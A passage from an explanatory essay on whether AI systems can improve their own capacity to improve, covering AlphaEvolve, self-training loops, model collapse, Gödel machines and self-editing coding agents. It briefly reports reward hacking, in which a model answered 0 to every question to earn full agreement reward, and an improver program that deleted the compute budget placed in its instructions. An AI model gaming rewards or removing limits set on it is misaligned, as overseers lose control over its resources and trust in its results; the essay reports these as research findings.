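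AlphaEvolve uses versions of Gemini, Google's main model family, and has improved a program that helps to train Gemini. The program is a kernel, a short piece of code that carries out one operation on the chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into blocks, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's other targets. The scheduling improvement recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, by the company's own figures.

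So Gemini had helped to shorten its own training, which no speech recogniser could do, but the gain in its capacity to improve was small. The two percentages imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5 percent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 percent. The faster kernel also gives the same products as the old one, so Gemini learns by the same algorithm as before.

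People still decide what counts as better. A user gives AlphaEvolve a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, all of which can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Other groups have since built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own software. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to the learning algorithm itself. Language models write new update rules for reinforcement learning but can't change the agent's network or optimiser. This restriction makes it possible to credit any gain to the new rule, but it also leaves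 most of the learning system unchanged.

### No free lunch

In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert proved that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet cited, might seem to make the search for better learning rules hopeless.

To see why, suppose a spam filter sees only whether a message contains a link and whether the sender is a stranger. That makes four kinds of message, and each kind can be spam or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. The filter learns the correct labels for three kinds and has to guess the fourth, a message from a stranger with a link. Whatever the three labels are, they fit exactly two worlds, one in which the fourth kind is spam and one in which it isn't. Any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. So every learner, even one that ignores its training data, guesses the fourth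 label correctly in 8 of the 16 worlds.

Suppose that in the real world a single fact always determines whether a message is spam. Only four worlds are like this: links mean spam, links mean safety, strangers send spam, or strangers are safe. A learner that looks for the one fact that fits its three examples gets the fourth kind right in all four of these worlds. This gain is offset in the other 12 worlds, where it is right in only four. An outer loop that practised on the four simple worlds could discover this learner, which would be an improvement for anyone living in one of them.

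Yudkowsky's point about patternless worlds applies here too. If each message is described by 20 yes-or-no facts instead of two, there are about a million kinds of message, and in almost all possible worlds their labels look random. But spam filters work, so our world isn't one of those patternless worlds. A better learner is better for some class of problems, and the problems that matter are the ones people face.

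Practice problems may not have to resemble the real ones closely to be useful. Gaspard discovered a new learning rule using 16 games generated by random neural networks, then tried it on the six human-designed games. The new rule beat the untrained rule on all six but lost to DQN on each. The discovery run was very small by DeepMind's standards, and a longer one might have done better.

For AI research, the important tasks include training very large models, and an outer loop can hardly practise on those. Few of VeLO's practice tasks involved models with even 25 million weights, and each update to VeLO drew on at least 10,000 tasks. No laboratory can train 10,000 frontier models to take one outer step, so a discovered rule has to work on small models first and then carry over to large ones. People who invent optimisers face the same problem, but they can reason about why a method should still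 work at a larger size, whereas an outer loop has only the scores from its practice tasks.

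## Can a model improve by training on its own output?

In self-play, a program improves by producing its own training data, without changing its learning rule as meta-learning does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, DeepMind's AlphaZero. It began by playing random moves, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a world-champion program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

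AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Before each move, the program searches through positions that might follow, which usually leads to a better choice than using the network's probabilities alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training moves the network's forecasts towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards those the search produced. The improved network guides the search in the next games. The rules give the correct result however strong the players become, so AlphaZero could go far beyond human play even if no one was able to evaluate its moves.

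AlphaZero became much better at its games, but its learning algorithm stayed as the designers wrote it. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, and used almost the same settings for all three. Mastering chess therefore didn't help it learn shogi faster, just as Deep Speech 2 would have taken as long to learn Mandarin a second time.

### Generate, judge, train

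A language model can learn from its own output in a similar way. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the learning algorithm trains the model on the accepted ones. Then the cycle repeats. The verifier may be the same model, instructed to grade the answers.

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones pass, so 82 percent of the accepted answers are right. A model that learned to write answers like these would go from 60 to 82 percent. If the verifier instead accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 30 right ones and 20 wrong ones would pass. The model would not improve, because the accepted answers would still be 60 percent right.

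The calculation is simpler in odds:

new odds of being right = old odds × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 3, so the new odds are 4.5. If the ratio stayed at 3, a second round would bring the model to 93 percent and a third to 98 percent.

But the ratio tends to fall, because the wrong answers that pass are the ones the verifier can't recognise as wrong. Suppose it always accepts one kind of mistake and rejects every other kind. After a round of training, the model makes only the first kind. The verifier now accepts everything the model writes, so the ratio is 1 and progress stops.

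### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called the available gain the generation-verification gap and measured it for many models that judged their own answers. The gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after the verifier has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. In the example above, it is 22 percentage points.

On grade-school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The answers also became less varied, so a large set of attempts was less likely to include a correct one. Part of the smaller models' gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

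On trivia questions, the gap was under one point to begin with, presumably because a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, even though sudoku should be ideal for self-training because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. One of these models solved 9 percent of the puzzles, and 26 percent of the solutions it accepted were right. Smaller models apparently couldn't check a grid reliably even with instructions.

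Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. The gap grew with the strength of the judge and shrank with the strength of the model being judged, because a model's mistakes become harder to spot as the model improves.

A model can improve by training on its own judgments, even though they add no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains the gain as "sharpening", which means shifting a model's probabilities towards the responses it rates most highly. A model may rate a good answer highly but seldom produce it, so finding one can take many attempts. Training makes the good answer likely on the first attempt. On this account, a model that already gives its top-rated answer cannot improve further this way.

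### Models that write their own problems

A training loop that generates and evaluates answers still needs problems to solve. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model also proposes its own programming tasks, and a computer checks them by running the code. This check is about as reliable as the rules of chess, but it works only for tasks that can be written as code.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the computer check. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

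1 − 2 × |p − ½|

before a penalty for repetitive problems. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, so the Challenger learns to write problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

A model with 4 billion weights raised its average score on several mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues checked the Solver's majority answers on 200 problems sampled from each of the first three rounds, treating the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. The accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79 percent to 69 and then 63 as the problems became harder. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but *AERO* (2026) reports the same trend in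 another system, where majority votes were right only 35 percent of the time by the fifth round.

A dependable judge doesn't guarantee better results, though. In tests by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero had a higher average mathematics score than Absolute Zero with all four models they tried. This may be because R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code. The problem-writer may not need to improve. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) used a frozen model to write problems and selected the ones that suited the current Solver. Its results were competitive with R-Zero's and took less than half the training time.

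A more basic weakness of majority voting is that it can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60 percent of the time, and another only 45 percent of the time, giving the same wrong answer the other 55 percent. Rewarding agreement with the majority pushes the model's accuracy towards 100 percent on the first problem and towards zero on the second. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that this reward drives the most probable answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right.

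A model can also earn the reward by always giving the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 training steps, gave 0 as its final answer to every question. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. In one case it correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still answered 0. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority answers rose briefly and then collapsed almost to zero.

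Not every self-labelling system fails this way. *RISE* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that training tolerates a moderate number of wrong labels but suffers when they accumulate. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) started with correct answers for a tenth of its problems, all easy ones. The model's own labels then became more accurate over three rounds, and it outperformed a model trained on correct answers for the whole set. A small share of correct answers from outside the model can evidently keep self-training from going wrong. It "remains unsettled" when models can do without such answers entirely, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

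### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Even when the verifier has the correct answers, researchers disagree about what the model gains. The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, with versions trained to reach verified answers. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

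1 − (1 − p)^k

The choice of k can change which model scores higher. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 16 percent. With 256 attempts (k = 256), the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first.

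Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them at larger values. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while somewhat reducing the variety of their solutions. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

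Other researchers have studied whether models can gain new abilities by combining old ones. In the arithmetic game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning helped a model solve games with more numbers than those in its training, and build expressions with structures that were not in its training. They argue that pass@k misses this kind of learning. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models were trained on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent after training on single problems. Because these figures are average accuracy, the base model might still have solved some of the same chains given enough attempts.

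*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to combine skills only if the model has already seen examples of combining them. After a model had seen worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended its skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it had mastered the separate steps. This conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the wider question as debated.

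The distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it new abilities may matter less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would finish more than a third of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would in practice give the model a new ability. But it would not help with a task that includes a step the model never gets right, and finding a new learning algorithm may be such a task.

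### Model collapse

Without a judge, training on generated data can make models worse. Researchers call this model collapse, and the best-known account of it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Errors build up as each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output.

One cause is sampling. Suppose a simple model learns how often each word occurs, and one rare word makes up a thousandth of the original text. If the model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from, there is a 37 percent chance that the rare word never appears. If it doesn't appear, the successor gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can write it. Over time other rare words disappear the same way, and the text becomes more uniform.

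The main reply is that developers don't usually throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that the error grew with every generation when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but soon levelled off when the output was added to the original data. If each generation adds as much text as there was to begin with, real text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine additions, but it still contains the rare words.

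The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* is more pessimistic. It describes collapse as a problem that also affects larger models and that even a small share of generated data can cause. These positions are partly compatible, because an error that levels off may still be higher than it would be with real data alone. Keeping the real data prevents runaway decline, but it doesn't make a model better than its data. That requires a way to select the better outputs, and collapse can happen when right and wrong answers are equally likely to be kept.

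### Does the judge improve too?

In many of these experiments, the quality of the judge limited how much the model could improve. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of the game determined whether it had won. A language model that judges its own work might keep improving past this limit if its judgment improved along with its answers.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) added a third model, a Judge that scores answers, to a Challenger and a Solver. They froze the Judge in one version and trained it in every round in the other. The two versions performed about equally for three rounds. Then the version with the frozen Judge levelled off, while the other kept improving until the experiment ended after ten rounds. The version with the trained Judge finished at 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, against 52.7 with the frozen Judge, and at 20.8 against 16.4 on open-ended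 tasks such as creative writing.

Training a Judge on its own scores would only reinforce its errors, so Chu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering, and an answer built from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single go. To check these assumptions, they asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer was better. It agreed with the first assumption 88 percent of the time at the start and about 66 percent later. It agreed with the second only 21 percent of the time in the first round, but 70 to 80 percent towards the end, when the Solver had become good enough at the subtasks.

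The Judge's accuracy on a separate test of judging rose from 92.6 to 94.0 percent. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer is more polished, it rose from 85.1 to 89.9 percent.

However, the Judge started as a ready-made model for scoring answers, so the system did not develop its standards from nothing. The results also give some reason to doubt that a judge's ability limits how much the system can improve. A frozen Judge with 3 billion weights led to a better overall score than a frozen one with 8 billion. With a Solver from another model family, the whole method added only about one point to the overall score.

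Other experiments support the main finding. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the model it judged improved, but training the two together reduced the errors. *VeriFine* (2026), which studies models that reason about physical actions, describes a cycle in which a better model exposes new mistakes by the judge, and correcting the judge lets the model improve again. The model's score rose from 60.6 to 71.6 over three rounds.

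But sometimes the training questions hold a system back, rather than the judge. *RemoteZero* (2026), on locating things in satellite images, found that progress had almost stopped by the sixth round when the set of questions stayed the same. When the researchers kept adding questions, both the model and its verifier continued to improve.

A Judge that learns is a modest step beyond AlphaZero. Because the Judge is part of the training process, improving it raised the Solver's capacity to improve, at least compared with using a frozen Judge. People still chose the learning algorithm and worked out which answers ought to be better. Chu and colleagues report that scores rose throughout the ten rounds, but don't claim that the gains per round grew.

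## What happens when a program rewrites the part of itself that makes improvements?

In all the systems described so far, people wrote at least the top level of the procedure that decides how the system changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a design without this restriction. A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

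The machine starts with axioms, which are statements it may use in proofs without proving them. They describe its hardware, its initial program, what its builders know about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula for how good an outcome is. The initial program includes a proof searcher. Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, that the searcher generates pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that using the paired program to rewrite the machine's code will increase utility.

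A useful rewrite also has to be better than waiting for another one. The machine must prove that

expected utility if it makes the rewrite now > expected utility if it keeps searching

Suppose a machine earns one point an hour and has 1,000 hours left. Deleting its proof searcher would free enough computing time to earn 1.2 points an hour, or 1,200 in total. If another 100 hours of searching were certain to produce a rewrite that doubles its original earnings, waiting would bring in 100 + 900 × 2 = 1,900 points, so it should keep the searcher. It may delete the searcher only after proving that waiting would not earn more. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite globally optimal, since the machine can't make a small improvement that rules out a bigger one.

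Nobody uses Gödel machines in practice, because proofs that a change will help are almost never available. Whether a change to a modern AI system helps depends on how it affects the behavior of a large neural network. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful for a coding agent but may worsen the performance of a model that works best with a different setup. Nobody has axioms that would settle whether the tool helps, but an engineer can try it and see.

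In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. But people can find useful rewrites without proving that they are useful. Engineers adopted Muon because it trained a network faster in their tests, and a Gödel machine could not have adopted it without first proving the benefit.

Walsh's point that the learning algorithm is a separate piece of software does not apply to a Gödel machine, which contains its own improvement procedure. The idea of a system that improves this procedure is therefore at least coherent. Experiments are needed to show how well a real system would do it.

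### STOP and the choice of base model

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced the proof searcher with a language model. They started from an improver, a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because an improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as input:

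new improver = old improver(old improver, score for improvers)

To score an improver, the program has it work on ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the solutions it returns.

The main task was a puzzle in which a solution has to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label shows whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some of the example labels are wrong. Over the first few rounds of self-improvement, the average score on fresh puzzles rose with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, probably because a weak model often damages the improver, which then has to make the next change.

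One of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs also beat the original on five tasks that were not used to improve it, though the gains varied widely. On 3-SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent. On a problem about assigning facilities to places, it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1.

GPT-4 added well-known search methods to the improver, such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck. This made the improver better at searching with the same language model. Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks "need not be better at optimizing itself". They scored the improver only on ordinary tasks, so the score couldn't show whether it had also become better at improving improvers.

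### An archive of self-edited agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the same idea to complete coding agents. Zhang and colleagues began with one simple agent, which consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. They never changed the model's weights. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, which produced a new agent. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive. When picking agents, the program favoured those that had high scores and had produced few working agents, but it gave every agent in the archive some chance.

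A run took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems it attempted, up from 20 percent for the starting agent. Some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, but this affected both agents. The best agent's improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and has a model choose the best one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

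Some of these gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5 percent of the problems, compared with 19.0 percent in the starting agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had been tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. How well a scaffold works evidently depends a good deal on the model and the benchmark.

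Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(The Polyglot figures in the table come from the 50 tasks used during the search.)

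When the starting agent made every edit, the editor could not improve, but the agents still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting the agents edit themselves added the other 11 points, but only in combination with the archive. Without an archive, agents that edited themselves gained only 3 points in total, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

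The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence about the capacity to improve. It was 51.3 percent in the full system and 32.5 percent when the starting agent did all the editing, or 41 working agents instead of 26 over 80 rounds. The self-edited agents had become better at producing agents that worked, although a working agent isn't necessarily better than its parent.

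The program meets a common definition of recursive self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies the term when a change that the program keeps also alters how it produces the next improvement. This definition doesn't require the next improvement to be larger or to use fewer resources.

### When the best agent is not the best ancestor

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since always editing the highest scorer worked much worse than spreading the edits around. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their experiment comes closest to measuring Walsh's distinction, and it does so in programming, where the two abilities ought to be most alike.

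Wang and colleagues borrowed the biological term "clade", meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. The "metaproductivity-performance mismatch" is the gap between an agent's clade metaproductivity and its own current score.

Since the program can't know what a lineage will eventually produce, it estimates this from the results so far:

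estimate = tasks passed by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tasks, and its two offspring passed 5 and 4 of the same number. Pooling the three results gives A an estimate of 21 out of 60, or 35 percent. Agent B passed 8 of 20, but its offspring passed 11 and 14, so its estimate is 33 out of 60, or 55 percent. A program that selects agents by their own scores would edit A again, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

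The program chooses an agent by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each agent from the range that its results make plausible and picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes wins even if its estimate is lower, and gets another chance. As the budget runs out, the program narrows the ranges and concentrates on the strongest clades.

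The Huxley-Gödel Machine also treats creating and testing agents as separate decisions. Earlier systems immediately tested every new agent on a full batch of tasks, even if it failed the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, and it creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least as large as the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. Promising agents get more tests, and less promising ones get fewer.

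To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues went back to the finished searches and compared the number the method had used to judge each agent with the score of that agent's best descendant. They did this for their own system, for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and for SICA, the program described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. The last two judge an agent by its own benchmark results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number predicted the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 would mean that it was no help. The weighted figures give more weight to agents with more tests.

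| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade estimate includes descendants' results, so it could have predicted the best descendant's results partly because it already included them. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant.

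Squaring the weighted correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for 8 to 20 percent of the variation in how well its best descendant did, while the clade estimate accounted for 39 to 61 percent. Task performance and the capacity to improve were therefore only loosely related, which supports Walsh's distinction even among coding agents. But better agents still tended to have better descendants, and all three methods produced agents that beat the one they started from, so the results don't support his pessimism.

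The mismatch may be smaller than these correlations suggest. A score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, which is as large as many of the differences between agents. Even if skill completely determined the capacity to improve, such noisy scores would predict it imperfectly. The clade estimate pools more tests, so some of its advantage may come from lower noise. On SWE-bench, its lead over SICA is much smaller in the unweighted figures.

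An agent's descendants also inherit its code. They may do well because the agent was good at editing or because it gave them a good starting point, and clade metaproductivity doesn't separate the two. The difference doesn't matter for choosing which agent to edit next, but it matters for Walsh's argument because only skill at editing is a capacity to improve in his sense.

Wang and colleagues then compared the three methods, allowing each 800 tests. GPT-5 edited the agents, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the SWE-bench tasks. From a starting score of 40 percent on 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and SICA 50.0. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was only two tasks, 34 to 32. SICA also ran into repeated errors partway through. On Polyglot, where the systems used Qwen3-Coder models and started at 20.3 percent,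 the methods finished in the same order, at 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent.

The saving in computing was larger. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it used 347, compared with 2,385. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also starts a new edit or test as soon as a processor is free, so its better choice of ancestors doesn't account for all of the saving.

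In a longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 problems, the system raised its score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent, beating every human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the benchmark's leaderboard. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 problems it had not practised on, from a related set called SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1 percent of them, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human design, with the same model. The lead over SWE-agent is a single problem, but building a scaffold as good as an expert's is still useful engineering.

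The first half of the system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, whose notion of clades inspired Wang and colleagues. The second half reflects a theorem in the paper, which shows that a program could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept if it knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. These assumptions remove much of what made the original machine impractical. The real program also has only estimates of clade metaproductivity, often from a few dozen tests.

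*Agent Plasticity* (2026) found a similar gap between language models. Frontier models played repeated rounds of chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. Their weights stayed frozen, but they could write and keep material for use in later rounds. Some made large, lasting gains in games held back for testing, while others barely improved. A model's current skill is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain from experience.

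### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, human-written step to analyse an agent's test results and produce instructions for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself.

This made little difference on coding. The new system raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers also tried it on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both. After 100 rounds, the hyperagents reached 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on robot rewards.

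A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these jobs by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, and its difference from the hyperagents wasn't statistically significant. The editable step mainly saved people from having to adapt the system themselves. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. The starting agent's zero on paper review is misleading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and some of the early progress came from fixing that.

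The robot task also tested whether an agent could handle a new goal. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made it jump, while agents from the hand-adapted system often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

The more important test was whether skill at improving agents would carry over to a new domain. The researchers used hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots to produce graders for Olympiad-level mathematics. The hyperagents scored 0.630 on improvement@50, a measure of the gain, according to VentureBeat. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had scored about zero.

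The researchers had also carried over the task agents, so the benefit might have come from better starting points. In a further comparison, however, nearly all of it came from the meta agent. This is the strongest evidence so far that a program can raise its capacity to improve by rewriting itself, because the comparison separates the meta agent's skill at editing code from the quality of the code it starts with.

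The result is less dramatic than the number makes it look, because the original grader, too, scored zero for answering in the wrong format. A meta agent that had learned to fix this problem in paper review would have an immediate advantage. The hyperagents had also built more general tools, including a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had worked. VentureBeat reports that they also kept track of the remaining rounds, trying ambitious changes early and small refinements late. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, agents often failed at this kind of planning.

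### More layers and more passes

Metaⁿ, which *Dalek* (2026) attributes to Kim and colleagues (2026), adds layers above the agent. According to Turing Post, each new layer examines the code, results and failures of those below it, then adds advice and reusable tools. The same fixed operation creates every layer, and the system stops adding them when the results converge. Recuris, which Turing Post also describes, changes an agent's memory instead. It uses failures from many tasks to revise what the agent stores, when the agent applies a skill and how it checks its progress.

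If a program finds all the useful changes the first time it rewrites its improver, further rewrites might not help much. *Organon* (2026) gives some evidence that later changes matter. Its agent searches for solutions to scientific and mathematical problems and can revise its own search procedure as it works. It first revised the procedure after a median of four attempts and made a median of 11 revisions per run.

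Several long plateaus ended after the agent made particular revisions to itself. In the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, the agent went 35 attempts without beating its record. It broke the record after changing how it allotted computing time to attempts that built on earlier ones. In another problem, the record stood for 41 attempts, until the agent began giving its workers the code of the strongest other solutions. The timing alone doesn't prove that the revisions caused these improvements, since an agent that revises itself 11 times will sometimes do so shortly before a lucky attempt.

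### Weights, scores and budgets

None of these experiments let the program change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues note that a coding agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its language model, but they left this for later work because it takes so much computing. The agents therefore became better at using a given model, and STOP's opposite results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 show that the outcome depends heavily on which model is used.

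Agents can already train other models. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, summarised by Turing Post, agents completed 5,111 training runs and raised the models' average benchmark score from 10.4 to 23.0 percent. But they tried a different training strategy in only about 2 percent of cases and otherwise adjusted details of their first plan. Giving them memory and feedback improved the results but did not make them change strategy more often. Prime Intellect's agents got stuck in much the same way on the NanoGPT speedrun.

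People also chose the benchmark that determined which changes counted as improvements. A benchmark has a maximum score, so total future gains can't exceed the points remaining, as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out. A system that starts at 40 percent has 60 points to gain. If every round added at least 2 points, it would reach the maximum within 30 rounds, so the gains must eventually shrink. Shrinking gains on such a test therefore don't show that the improver can no longer find improvements. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, avoids a fixed test by letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but a changing test makes it harder to tell how much the agents have improved.

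The third limit was on the amount of computing, which the researchers set as a number of rounds, model calls or tests. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote this budget into the improver's instructions, but later versions of the improver deleted it. Such limits should therefore be kept where the program can't change them.

### Search or a better improver?

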